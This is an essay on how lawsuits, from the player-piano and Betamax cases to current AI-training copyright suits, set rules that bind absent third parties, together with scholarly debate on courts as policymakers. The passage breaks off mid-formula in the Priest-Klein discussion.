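# Lawsuits as AI policymaking and the absence of affected third parties

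## How a lawsuit between two parties makes rules for others

In a civil lawsuit, people or organisations (the plaintiffs) sue others (the defendants) in court. These parties have the right to give evidence, to settle and to appeal. Their dispute can also affect people who had no part in it. If a judge rules that a company may copy books for some purpose, rival companies, writers and publishers read the ruling, and some of them act on it. They are absent third parties, meaning that the ruling affects their conduct or interests but they are not parties to the case. Those who act on the ruling are following a de facto rule, a norm that no legislature or agency adopted.

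In June 2025, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. They had accused Meta of copying their books to train large language models, the text-generating software behind chatbots. Judge Vince Chhabria tried to limit the ruling's reach. He wrote that because the case was not a class action, the ruling affected only the rights of those thirteen, "not the countless others whose works Meta used" (quoted by PBS in *Judge tosses authors' AI training copyright lawsuit against Meta*). Sixteen months later, the defendants in a New York copyright case against OpenAI were relying on his ruling, and the Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents copyright owners, argued in a brief that they should not.

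### The steps of a federal suit

A lawsuit begins with a complaint. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the plaintiff describes the harm, explains how the defendant caused it, and asks for money, an order that the defendant stop, or a declaration of the plaintiff's rights. The plaintiff also needs standing, which U.S. Courts defines as a connection to the matter and harm from it, so someone who merely dislikes where the law is heading cannot start a case.

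Next comes discovery, in which the parties exchange documents and the names of witnesses, and their lawyers question witnesses under oath. An outsider speaks only as a witness, answering the lawyers' questions. The parties therefore decide what goes into the record that later judges work from.

Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the important facts are not in real dispute. Chhabria ruled at this stage, and the thirteen authors' choices in discovery weighed heavily on the result. *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, quotes him as writing that the decision stood only for the point that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". The Authors Guild, a writers' association, read him as wanting another expert report or other data on how Meta's model, Llama, had hurt or might hurt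 the authors' sales. Other authors whose books Meta had copied could not supply that evidence.

If the case goes to trial, the parties present testimony and other evidence to a jury or to a judge alone. The judge decides what evidence to admit, and the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. A dissatisfied party may appeal, ordinarily within 30 days, according to a flow chart from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. If both parties accept the judgment, an outsider who objects to it usually cannot challenge it.

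Few disputes reach trial. *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government*, a Congressional Research Service report, gives a median of 33.7 months from filing to trial for civil cases in the year to June 2026. The parties may settle at any point, and many do.

### How a case reaches people outside it

The best-known way a lawsuit makes rules for others is through precedent, an earlier decision that later courts must follow (binding) or may follow (persuasive). The federal system has 94 district courts, where trials happen. Above them are 12 regional courts of appeals, each covering an area called a circuit, and the Supreme Court is above them all. As Wayne (2025) explains in *Which Court Is Binding?*, a court must follow decisions only from higher courts that cover its location. Other opinions matter only to the extent that the court finds their reasoning convincing.

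A trial court's ruling binds the parties but not other courts. *Because Someone Said So, That's Why* (2015), from the law firm Robins Kaplan, quotes the Seventh Circuit's statement that such a decision "binds no judge in any other case", except through preclusion, the doctrine that stops people from relitigating what a court has already decided. Even the same judge may rule differently in the next case. By contrast, every district court in the circuit must follow an appeals court's ruling, and later panels of the same appeals court normally do too. The Supreme Court takes few cases, so the appeals court often has the last word. The Federal Judicial Center quotes Justice Byron White as saying in 1984 that each appeals court is "for all practical purposes the final expositor" of federal law in its area.

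An Oregon case shows how a ruling can affect people who were not parties to the lawsuit. In 2003, Bob Camreta, a child protection caseworker, and a deputy sheriff interviewed a nine-year-old girl at school about suspected abuse by her father. They had no warrant or parental consent, and her mother sued them. The Ninth Circuit held that the interview violated the Constitution, but it did not make the men pay damages because no earlier ruling had made that clear. The judges said they decided the constitutional question to guide child welfare officials. Oregon then revised its legal advice to its caseworkers, including those who had not been parties.

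The two men had won, but they appealed because the ruling governed how Camreta would do his job from then on. In *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that officials in that position could ask it for review. It then found the case moot because the girl had moved to Florida and was nearly eighteen, and it vacated the constitutional ruling. That ended the binding force of a rule that had come from one family's suit but covered every school interview in the circuit.

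The holding of an opinion, the part needed to reach the result, makes precedent. Other remarks are dicta and bind no one. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used material derived from the legal database Westlaw to build an AI search tool. It was the first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The judges stressed that they were not deciding a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expected the reasoning to come up in such cases almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

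Courts can also come to treat dicta as settled law. In 2015 the Supreme Court remarked in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* that a federal agency making a rule must respond to significant public comments. The Court did not need to decide that question, and the governing statute contains no explicit duty to respond, as Levin (2025) points out in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*. Appeals courts have relied on the remark without qualification ever since. Levin regards it as the end of a long trend that most administrative lawyers already accepted, which may explain why few objected. Precedent lock-in is the general tendency of an early ruling to narrow later choices through binding force, imitation and reliance.

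A judge's orders during a case can affect outsiders before the case sets any precedent. The judge may order a company in the case to keep or hand over records that include its customers' messages, and the customers may learn of the order only later. An order to stop selling a product also affects the people who use it.

An ordinary settlement is a contract between the people who sign it, and no judge decides the legal question. But once its terms are public, later plaintiffs can ask for the same payment and later defendants can offer the same promises. A class action affects others more directly, because a few named people represent the whole class, and the result binds every member who does not opt out.

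The threat of a suit can change behaviour before any ruling. In *Camreta* the Supreme Court thought a second suit unlikely, because the prospect of damages "will force the official to change his conduct". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Ross closed its legal research platform in 2021, citing the cost of being sued. The appeals court ruled five years later. Ross's users were not parties to the case, and they had lost the service whatever the judges later decided. It is hard to know how often this happens, because nobody keeps a list of products that companies dropped after a lawyer's letter.

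### Ways in for an outsider

An outsider can file an amicus brief, a written argument that the court may read but need not answer, as the Library Copyright Alliance did with the Internet Archive and other groups in the *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief* (2025). An outsider can also ask to intervene, which means joining the case as a party, and the judge decides whether the request meets Rule 24 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A class member can object to a proposed class settlement, which takes effect only if the judge approves it as fair. The Justice Department can give the federal government's view in a case to which the government is not a party by filing a statement of interest or an amicus brief, such as its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* in *Camreta*.

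### Lawsuits, agency rules and statutes

A national rule can come from a court, Congress or an agency. Congress can pass a statute or give an agency the power to make rules, usually through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone interested, typically for at least 30 days, and publishes the final rule with its reasons and its responses to the comments (Congressional Research Service, *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, 2026). To amend or repeal a rule, the agency must generally go through the same procedure again (Harvard EELP, *Regulatory Process Summary*, 2025).

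| | Lawsuit | Notice-and-comment rule | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A plaintiff with standing | An agency, using power that Congress gave it | A member of Congress who introduces a bill |
| Who may speak | The parties; outsiders mainly by brief | Anyone, in writing | Members of Congress; witnesses whom committees invite; anyone who writes or lobbies |
| Must anyone answer comments? | No duty to answer an amicus brief | Yes, the significant ones | No |
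| How it is revised | Appeal, a later ruling by a higher court, or a new statute | The same procedure again; Congress or a court can also overturn it | A new statute; a court can strike it down if it is unconstitutional |

In principle the agency hears from the most people, but agencies sometimes issue major rules before asking for comments. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that agencies issued 128 of the 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025 without first publishing a proposal. Of those 128 rules, 55 were related to the COVID-19 pandemic. Agencies nearly always invited comments on the 128 after issuing them. Levin cites another legal scholar, Jonathan Weinberg, who concluded that officials pay closest attention to industry and other experienced participants, and less to ordinary citizens.

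An agency can reopen its own rule when it learns that it got something wrong, but a court has to wait until somebody with standing brings another case. This difference matters a good deal for new technology.

### Fair use and the judge's discretion

Most of the American disputes over copying machines, search engines and AI training turn on fair use, the copyright defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges developed it, and Congress wrote it into the copyright statute in 1976. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights* (2008) prints the section with the House committee's notes on it. A judge must consider at least these four factors:

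1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work.
3. How much of the work the user took, and how important that portion was, relative to the whole.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Congress deliberately attached no weights to the factors and set no threshold for any of them. The committee wrote that it had "no disposition to freeze the doctrine in the statute" in a time of rapid technological change, and that courts must be free to adapt it case by case. There is a decent argument for that choice, since legislators in 1976 could hardly have drafted a sensible rule for language models. But it means that the judge in each section 107 case has to decide how much lost income for writers outweighs how much benefit from a new machine, which is a policy question.

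In June 2025, two judges of the same court ruled, two days apart, that training language models on books was highly transformative, meaning roughly that it put the books to a new purpose, and that it was fair use on the facts before them. Much of the press read this as a general endorsement, but each ruling was narrow, as the law firm Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) pointed out. The judges also disagreed about "market dilution", the harm to authors when machine-written books flood the market. Chhabria thought the fourth fair use factor the most important and suggested that AI companies could lose because of market dilution. William Alsup, ruling for the AI company Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, had given that worry no weight. The statute supports either reading. By November 2026, US courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work, according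 to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

Precise rules are possible, and Congress had some before it in 1976. Members of a House subcommittee had urged educators, authors and publishers to settle the awkward question of what teachers could copy by negotiating among themselves. Under the resulting guidelines, a teacher could give a class a complete poem of less than 250 words, or a prose excerpt of up to 1,000 words or a tenth of the work, whichever was less. Teachers could apply these limits without a lawyer. The committee printed the guidelines in its report, despite strong criticism from the American Association of University Professors and the Association of American Law Schools, which thought the limits were too restrictive for the teachers who would have to follow them.

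So no way of making rules guarantees that the people affected can take part, and scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether courts are the wrong place to make them. People absent from a case may lose little if one of the parties makes the same argument with the same facts, or if the next court can start afresh. They lose more when no party shares their interest, and more still once others have built on the ruling. Disputes from the player piano to AI training differ in all these respects, but each raises the question of whether, and how much, the absence of affected people matters.

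## Player pianos, cable television and video recorders, 1908–1992

A player piano plays mechanically from a roll of perforated paper. As the roll passes over a row of air ducts, each hole lets in air that sounds a note. In 1902, 70,000 to 75,000 player pianos were in use in the United States, and manufacturers made at least a million rolls that year. The manufacturers could use a song without paying its writer.

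White-Smith, a Boston music publisher, owned the copyright in two songs by Adam Geibel, "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", and sued the Apollo Company, which sold player pianos and rolls. White-Smith argued that copyright protected a melody in whatever form it was recorded, and Apollo replied that it protected only the tangible thing, the printed sheet. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Apollo in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), defining a copy of a composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". According to most of the testimony, even people who made rolls could not read them as music, so the justices treated a roll as part of a machine. Justice William Day conceded that manufacturers might be using music without paying for it, but he thought that was a matter for the legislature.

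Geibel was not a party, because he had assigned his rights to the publisher. The U.S. Supreme Court's list of counsel shows that the composer Victor Herbert supported White-Smith, and that three other instrument and roll companies, Connorized, De Kleist and Wurlitzer, supported Apollo. No phonograph company is on the list, although the ruling also protected record makers by analogy, since nobody can read the groove of a record either. When the suit began, the phonograph trade "knew nothing and cared less" about it, according to *Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908) in the trade magazine The Talking Machine World. Nobody represented the people who bought rolls, though Apollo's interest in cheap music was close to theirs.

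### The two-cent licence

Congress was already working on the question when the justices ruled. The law professor Jessica Litman (1989) reconstructed the process from transcripts in *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change*. In 1905 and 1906 the Librarian of Congress held conferences to draft a new copyright law. He invited authors, composers, publishers, libraries and printers' unions, all of which the existing law favoured, but not the piano-roll, phonograph or film industries. He asked the National Educational Association to represent the public, and its delegates came to some sessions but did not take an active part. The resulting bill would have made it illegal to manufacture rolls or records without the copyright owner's permission.

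At the congressional hearings, the companies left out of the conferences called the procedure scandalous. Congress heard much the same people as the Court, as well as the phonograph companies. Apollo's lawyer, John O'Connell, testified for the roll makers, as did the lawyers who had spoken for Connorized and De Kleist in court. Herbert and his lawyer testified in 1908.

Roll and phonograph makers charged that a rival, the Aeolian Company, which made player pianos and rolls, had conspired with music publishers over the bill. Under the alleged deal, Aeolian would promise to pay royalties in return for a monopoly on rolls of popular songs. The House committee's report on the 1909 Act gave the danger of monopoly as a reason for limiting the composers' new right.

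The limit was a compulsory licence, which takes away a copyright owner's power to refuse permission for a particular use. Under the 1909 Act the owner of a song could decide whether anyone recorded it, which reversed the result of White-Smith's case. But once the owner had let one company make a roll or record, any other company could make its own version by paying two cents for each copy it made. Aeolian could therefore still be the first to record a hit, but could not stop its competitors from recording it afterwards.

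The industries worked out this arrangement among themselves. At the end of the 1908 hearings, a representative of popular songwriters offered to negotiate with the manufacturers and publishers. Representative Currier, who chaired the House committee, promised that a bill they agreed on would pass. Congress enacted the bill within a month of its introduction in February 1909 and did not change the two-cent rate until 1976.

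Part of the 1908 ruling also lasted until then. Congress had given composers a new right without changing what counted as a copy, so a copy still had to be something a person could read. *Music tells us of things we have not seen*, a study of the testimony in the case, notes the case's importance for later debates over copyright in computer code. Code, like piano rolls, was once punched on paper and hard to read without a machine. The suit affected programmers, who could not have taken part because their profession did not exist until decades later.

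### Cable systems and distant stations

The 1909 Act also gave copyright owners the right to perform certain works in public. The meaning of "perform" mattered when cable television arrived. In the hills around Clarksburg and Fairmont, West Virginia, rooftop antennas picked up few stations or none. The Fortnightly Corporation put large antennas on the hills and ran cables to about 13,000 homes, charging $3.75 to $5 a month. United Artists Television, which had licensed films to the stations whose signals Fortnightly picked up, sued because Fortnightly had no licence of its own.

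Two lower courts held that Fortnightly was performing the films. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them by five votes to one in *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television, Inc.* (1968). The majority reasoned that broadcasters perform and viewers do not, and that a cable system only helps viewers receive what a broadcaster has already released. In its view, a householder could string a wire from an antenna on a hill without infringing, so a company could do the same for a whole town.

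Outside groups mostly supported the copyright owner in Fortnightly v. United Artists. The Directors Guild and the Screen Actors Guild had already appeared as amici when the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled in 1966. In the Supreme Court, broadcasters, writers, composers and others filed seven amicus briefs supporting United Artists, while the cable industry's association filed the only one supporting Fortnightly. No group of subscribers filed, so they depended on their cable company to make their case.

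The Justice Department tried to represent wider interests. It first asked the justices to wait for Congress, then proposed a compromise under which cable systems would count as performing the programmes they carried but would have an implied licence inside a station's normal reception area. The majority declined and wrote, "That job is for Congress." Congress was not close to doing it. The House had passed a copyright revision bill in 1967 after removing its section on cable, because members wanted the committee responsible for communications to handle it. Justice Abe Fortas, who dissented, also preferred a solution from Congress but thought it risky to assume that one would come soon. He would have followed a 1931 ruling against a hotel that piped radio broadcasts into its rooms, and left the industry's existing arrangements alone until Congress acted.

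The ruling soon decided most of a case between other companies. CBS and other programme producers had sued the cable operator Teleprompter in 1964, and the two sides had agreed to wait for the outcome of Fortnightly's case. The trial judge then dismissed the suit because of that outcome. On appeal, the producers stressed that Teleprompter brought in distant stations, once from more than 450 miles away, that no household antenna could pick up. They also argued that imported programmes would spoil the market for reruns. In *Teleprompter Corp. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six to three that distance made no difference. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that he would have agreed with Fortas in 1968, but with the earlier decision "on the books", he argued only for confining it to its facts, an early example of precedent lock-in.

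Viewers had some presence this time, because the Consumers Union joined an amicus brief. In a footnote, the majority also mentioned some commentators' worry that if cable systems had to buy licences, subscribers might pay twice for the same programmes, once through the prices of advertised goods and again through their cable bills. But the justices held that litigation under a law older than television could not settle such questions, and they again left them to Congress.

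Congress responded with the Copyright Act of 1976, which overturned the 1968 ruling and brought cable systems under copyright, as the law firm Finnegan explains. The Act created another statutory licence, which let cable operators carry broadcast programmes without asking each owner, in return for fees based largely on their receipts from subscribers. Operators could pass the fees on, so the double payment was a real possibility. The licence came eight years after the justices had first referred the matter to Congress. During those years cable companies had grown, without paying for broadcast programmes, into an industry that legislators could hardly ignore.

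### The Betamax case

In 1976 Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax, a recorder that let people tape television programmes at home. They claimed that owners who taped their films were infringing copyright and that Sony was liable because it had sold them the machines. They sought damages from Sony and an order against further sales, but nothing from the owners, who were also their audience.

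One home user, William Griffiths, was formally a defendant, but he was a client of the studios' own law firm and the studios sought no relief against him. He had about a hundred tapes, and he had kept some Universal programmes only because the studios' lawyers asked him not to erase them. He was a useful witness for the studios but hardly an advocate for other viewers.

The trial judge learned much more about those viewers from surveys. Each side had questioned several hundred Betamax owners in 1978. In the studios' survey, 75.4% used the machine at least half the time for time-shifting, which means recording a programme to watch once later. In Sony's, 96% had recorded programmes they would otherwise have missed, and over 80% watched at least as much ordinary television as before. In both surveys, many owners kept libraries of tapes. The studios admitted that they had suffered no actual harm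 so far, and the judge found their predictions of future harm speculative.

Sony also called copyright owners who disagreed with the studios. Officials of the baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they did not object to home taping. Fred Rogers, who owned the children's programme *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, called taping a real service to families. Testifying let them put facts in the record, which they could not have done through an amicus brief.

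The trial judge ruled for Sony in 1979. The Ninth Circuit reversed in 1981 and suggested that the judge might order Sony to pay a continuing royalty, which would have amounted to a compulsory licence written by a court. Members of Congress quickly introduced bills, some to exempt home taping and others to put a royalty on recorders and blank tapes. A House subcommittee held hearings in 1982, but no bill passed.

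The Supreme Court heard the case in January 1983. It had not finished studying the case by the end of its term, so it ordered a second argument for October. Sony won by five votes to four in January 1984. *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984) lists 27 amicus briefs. Fifteen supported Sony, mostly from electronics companies and retailers but also from the American Library Association and a Virginia consumer council. Ten supported the studios, including briefs from writers' groups, a stage employees' union and the record industry. A group of states and a New York bar committee filed the other two. The justices therefore heard from many interests besides the named parties.

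However, the justices limited what such briefs could do. The studios had tried to use the statements of friendly copyright owners as evidence and to present their suit as something like a class action. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the amici's wishes were "no substitute for a class action" and did not influence the decision. He also gave great weight to copyright owners who were not suing, and few rulings have considered absent third parties so directly. The two studios accounted for well under a tenth of television programming, and an order against the Betamax would have affected the owners of the rest. He concluded that a copyright owner could not win such a case against a seller of copying equipment unless the remedy affected only that owner's programmes or the owner spoke for virtually all the others with an interest.

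The majority held that private time-shifting was fair use because the studios had shown no likely harm from it. It then borrowed a principle from patent law and held that selling a copying device does not by itself make a company liable for its customers' infringement if the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The justices did not say how much lawful use was enough, because time-shifting met any plausible standard.

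That second step mattered a good deal to future inventors. The maker of a new device only had to show that the device had real lawful uses, which is much easier for a general-purpose machine than proving that most customers would use it lawfully. The maker also did not need permission from film studios or record companies. Makers of CD burners, digital video recorders and portable music players benefited from a rule that Sony had won for itself. They lost little by being absent from the case, because Sony wanted what they would have wanted. In 2005 the Supreme Court narrowed the protection by holding that companies which actively promote infringement are liable for it.

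Betamax owners got less from the Supreme Court's ruling, because the justices did not decide whether viewers could lawfully keep a library of tapes, though both surveys showed that many did. Sony could go on selling recorders without an answer, so it had little reason to press for one.

### Digital tape and the bargain of 1992

Stevens had invited Congress to take "a fresh look at this new technology", but Congress never put a royalty on video recorders. In music, digital audio tape let people copy a recording, and then copy the copy, without losing quality. In 1990 the songwriter Sammy Cahn and several music publishers sued Sony over its digital recorders. They dropped the suit the next year, when the music and electronics industries agreed on legislation.

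Congress passed their agreement as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Makers and importers pay royalties of 2% of the price of digital audio recorders and 3% of the price of blank digital media, which copyright owners and performers share. Recorders must contain a system that blocks copies of copies. In return, consumers who copy music for noncommercial use with the covered equipment are protected from infringement suits, as are the companies that sell it. A lawsuit had again helped bring about a statute, this time without a ruling. A House subcommittee considering the bill in 1992 reprinted Litman's article in its hearing record, so legislators had an account of how such bargains tended to turn out.

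Litman's central finding is that compromises among industry representatives shortchanged whoever was absent. Film producers had taken no part in the bargaining over the 1909 Act. In 1911 they learned they could be liable for filming novels without permission, when the publisher of *Ben Hur* won its case against the Kalem Company, which then settled for $25,000. The producers went to Congress and negotiated an amendment with the theatre industry in 1912. The deal, made without novelists, sharply reduced the damages they could collect from film companies. Litman thought that industries which did not yet exist fared worst, since they competed with everyone in the negotiations and could not lobby. In her reading, the 1976 Act repeated the pattern by giving copyright owners broad rights that covered future technologies and giving narrow exceptions to the users who had taken part in the bargaining.

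The 1992 Act fits her account well. Its definitions described the digital recorders of the day and left out general-purpose computers, which soon became the main way to copy music. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, fell outside the Act because it copied music from a computer's hard drive. Courts were still using the rule from Sony's case at that time, because it did not depend on a particular machine.

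The history also gives reasons to qualify Litman's point. An organised industry that nobody invited could still block a bill, as roll makers and later broadcasters did. That is much more power than a company gets from filing an amicus brief. Newcomers also sometimes profited from old bargains by luck. The 1909 Act exempted coin-operated music machines because publishers thought that songs played in penny arcades sold sheet music, and jukebox makers later built a business on the exemption. Nimmer (2004), in *Codifying Copyright Comprehensibly*, judged the drafting of copyright law more kindly than Litman did. He thought it was sound in 1976 and good until 1992, but declined markedly afterwards. However, he was assessing the quality of the provisions, and a well-drafted bargain can still leave people out.

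Alternatives to bargaining have been hard to sustain. In the late 1950s the head of the Copyright Office tried to keep policymaking inside the office, with experts only advising. Lawyers and industry groups disliked the resulting proposals, and his successor went back to seeking compromises among these groups. Litman found one clear exception, a 1980 software amendment that came from an expert commission. She expected no meaningful reform of the process and instead recommended flexible provisions that apply generally.

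Fair use is a provision of that kind, and it served the makers of later devices better than the 1992 Act did. But a company that relies on a flexible standard may have to pay for a long court defence. Sony was large enough to keep selling recorders through eight years of litigation, and it won by a single vote.

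## The argument over courts as policymakers, 1974–2009

While the film studios were suing Sony, other American judges were supervising school systems, prisons and mental hospitals, sometimes for decades, after civil rights suits against the officials who ran them. Legal scholars disagreed about whether judges were suited to this work, and their arguments also apply to technology cases.

### Bringing more people into the courtroom

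Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, defended the judges in a well-known article, *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976). He described the traditional lawsuit as a fight between two sides over something that has already happened, which ends with the judgment. In a school desegregation suit, by contrast, many groups take part, much of the evidence concerns the future, and the lawyers negotiate a detailed order that the judge continues to supervise. Chayes thought judges could do this well because federal judges do not face elections, they have to respond to a complaint even when it is politically awkward, and the parties have strong reasons to dig up information that officials would miss.

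He knew that some of the people affected would still be absent, but an active judge could look for them. In a suit over conditions in Texas prisons, for instance, the judge ordered the US government to join as an amicus with all the rights of a party, so that it could investigate the prisoners' complaints. The judge later found constitutional violations throughout the system and ordered sweeping changes, as Fiss recounts in *Against Settlement* (1984).

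Donald Horowitz, a lawyer and political scientist, was much less hopeful. In *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977) he distinguished historical facts (what happened between the parties) from social facts (the recurring patterns of behaviour that a policy depends on). Trials are suited to establishing historical facts. A witness can say whether the police had a warrant for one search, but not how a new rule about warrants will change what thousands of officers do. The judge also chooses mainly among the remedies the parties propose, and may never learn how the ruling worked unless somebody sues again.

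One of Horowitz's four case studies concerned a 1971 order that required the public schools of Washington, D.C., to keep per-pupil spending on teachers' pay at each elementary school within 5% of the average. The case focused on spending because the lawyers could prove differences in it, while it was harder to determine whether equal spending would help poor children learn.

The surveys of owners in the Betamax trial partly answer Horowitz, because courts can evidently handle social facts when the parties have the money and the motive to collect them. But neither side had a reason to study people whose interests did not affect the outcome, such as future makers of other recording devices.

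### Fuller's spider web

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought some problems were unsuited to courts, however good the evidence. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), he argued that a court, unlike a judge at a livestock fair, guarantees the people affected a chance to present evidence and reasoned arguments. In his view, courts should not decide problems that make this chance meaningless.

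Fuller called such problems polycentric, or many-centred, a term he took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. He asked his readers to imagine courts setting every wage and price. A rise in the price of aluminium might change the proper price of thirty kinds of steel and twenty kinds of plastic, and each of those changes would have further effects. Many people would be affected, and a rise of three cents a pound would affect different people from a rise of five cents, so the court could not say who should be heard until it had chosen the price.

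He compared this to a spider web, where a pull on one strand spreads tension across the whole web in a complicated pattern. Doubling the pull does not simply double the tension everywhere, because a weak strand may snap and change the pattern.

His example of an ordinary lawsuit with a hidden problem of this kind is one in which a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If nothing distinguishes that crossing from the others, the railway now has reason to build underpasses along the whole line. Blasting accidents during construction might then kill more people than the underpasses would save. The injured person and the railway could argue about one crossing, but the workers who would do the blasting were not parties to the case.

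Fuller saw only two suitable ways to handle strongly polycentric problems: management by someone in charge and agreement among those concerned. The copyright bargains of 1909 and 1992 were agreements of this sort, but they left out people who were not at the negotiations, as a lawsuit can.

He also conceded that almost every case has polycentric elements, so the question is when they become too important for a court to manage. That depends partly on how judges treat precedent. If later judges feel free to reformulate a rule as unforeseen problems appear, a series of cases can absorb complications that no single case could. The underpass ruling, for example, would do little damage if the next judge could consider the whole railway line. Courts can safely take on less if judges read earlier decisions strictly.

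### Repeat players and settlements

A series of cases corrects a rule only if somebody brings the right cases, and some litigants have more influence than others over which cases are brought. In *Why the "haves" come out ahead* (1974), the law professor Marc Galanter divided litigants into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who go often. A person hurt in a car crash is a one-shotter, and the insurance company on the other side is a repeat player.

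The insurer has the usual advantages of experience, such as specialist lawyers and standard forms. It can also influence the legal rules by choosing which cases to settle. If it expects to lose a case in a way that would help future claimants, it can offer a generous settlement to avoid a ruling. If a case looks likely to produce a precedent that helps insurers, it can refuse to settle and appeal. The injured person has little reason to refuse a generous settlement for the sake of strangers. Over many years the precedents may come to favour insurers even if every judge is fair, and they also apply to the next person hurt in a crash.

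Galanter's article became one of the best known in its field, and the University of Wisconsin held a conference on its influence in 1998, as Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer explain in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*. The evidence is less impressive than the theory. In *A Classic at 25*, Lempert reviewed articles that extended or tested Galanter's thesis and concluded that nobody had yet shown repeat playing to be important in litigation. He was not even sure that richer parties do better in court. *‘To Have and Have Not’*, an economic study of historical court records, found that people who sued repeatedly tended to be wealthier. This supports Galanter's assumption that wealth and repeat playing go together, but it does not establish that repeat players get the rules they want. The Betamax case also shows a limit to the theory, since both sides were large companies that cared about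 the rule and could afford to appeal.

In the early 1980s, many judges and lawyers were promoting settlement as a cheaper and friendlier way to end disputes. Owen Fiss, a Yale law professor, objected that they were picturing a quarrel between neighbours of roughly equal means, when many suits set an injured worker against a corporation or a member of a minority against a police department. The poorer side may be unable to predict the result, may need money immediately, and may be unable to pay for a trial. The defendant knows this and can lower its offer.

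Fiss also asked who may consent on behalf of a group. A union president may settle to protect his own position. In a class action the representatives in effect appoint themselves, and whatever kept most members from suing will also keep them from answering a notice about the settlement. Judges who review the deal have to compare it with the judgment they imagine a trial would have produced, and they get little help because both sides want the deal approved and neither will point out its faults.

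His larger objection was that courts exist to interpret the law for the public, and they cannot do that when the parties settle. He wanted others to stop treating a settlement as equal to a judgment, because when parties settle "society gets less than what appears". He did not, however, want to force people to litigate.

Other scholars found Fiss's argument too sweeping. *Three Things To Be Against* (2010) describes two extreme reactions to it. Some readers would find it as obvious as an article against corruption, while enthusiasts for settlement would find it as strange as an article against progress. The paper calls for a more nuanced view.

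Settlement can protect absent third parties because it leaves the legal question open, whereas a weak plaintiff who loses on appeal may set a bad precedent for everyone else. Fiss thought a judgment could fairly affect outsiders because the judge tests what the parties say against independent standards. His argument therefore depends on how well a judge can look beyond what the parties present.

### The vivid single case

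Frederick Schauer, a scholar of law and free speech, argued in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that a real dispute may mislead a judge about the other disputes a rule would govern. Lawyers traditionally regard a real dispute as an advantage, because it lets the judge see how a rule would work in practice.

A judge who gives a reason for a decision is making something like a rule, because later courts will apply the reason to other people. To choose a good rule, the judge needs a fair picture of the disputes it will cover. Psychologists have found that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example (the availability heuristic). Somebody buying insurance a week after a hurricane, for instance, will overestimate the chance of another. A judge can most easily think of the case at hand, and so may overestimate how common disputes like it are.

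Judges may not overcome the problem even if they know about it. People who start from a particular example tend to adjust too little from it, even after a warning, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. The judge also has to decide the case, and will naturally prefer a rule that gives the right result for the parties in court.

Schauer's clearest illustration is *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), in which the U.S. Supreme Court extended its test for scientific witnesses to other experts. The expert in the case blamed a faulty design for the failure of a tyre that was bald and had been badly repaired several times. The justices wrote a rule that suited a very weak expert, without serious data on how many experts were like him. In a more famous example, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), officials in Alabama were using libel suits against supporters of the civil rights movement, and the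 justices responded by making it very hard for any public official to win a libel suit. Schauer did not claim that this rule was wrong, but he thought the same justices would have written a different one if they had just been asked for a rule about libel.

He admitted that he might have picked unrepresentative examples, so they show only that the distortion can happen. An experiment that Rachlinski describes in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006) gives the claim some support. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked people to decide a libel claim over a message posted on an internet bulletin board, which meant judging whether the board was like a newspaper. Some participants read that the defendant had a good character and others that he had a bad one. Those who read the favourable description were more inclined to decide for him, and their view on the general question of whether the internet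 resembled a newspaper shifted to match. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024) later applied Schauer's and Rachlinski's ideas to lawsuits over AI.

### Why the cases in court are unusual

The distortion matters more because judges do not see a random sample of disputes, in which the odd cases would average out over time. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained how this selection happens in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). They started from the premise that a trial costs more than a settlement, so the parties need a reason to go to trial.

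Suppose the plaintiff thinks the chance of winning is *p*, and the defendant thinks the plaintiff's chance is *q*. The award would be *A*, a trial would cost the two sides *C* in total, and a settlement would cost them *S*. They go to trial only if

(*p* − *q*) × *A* > *C* − *S*.

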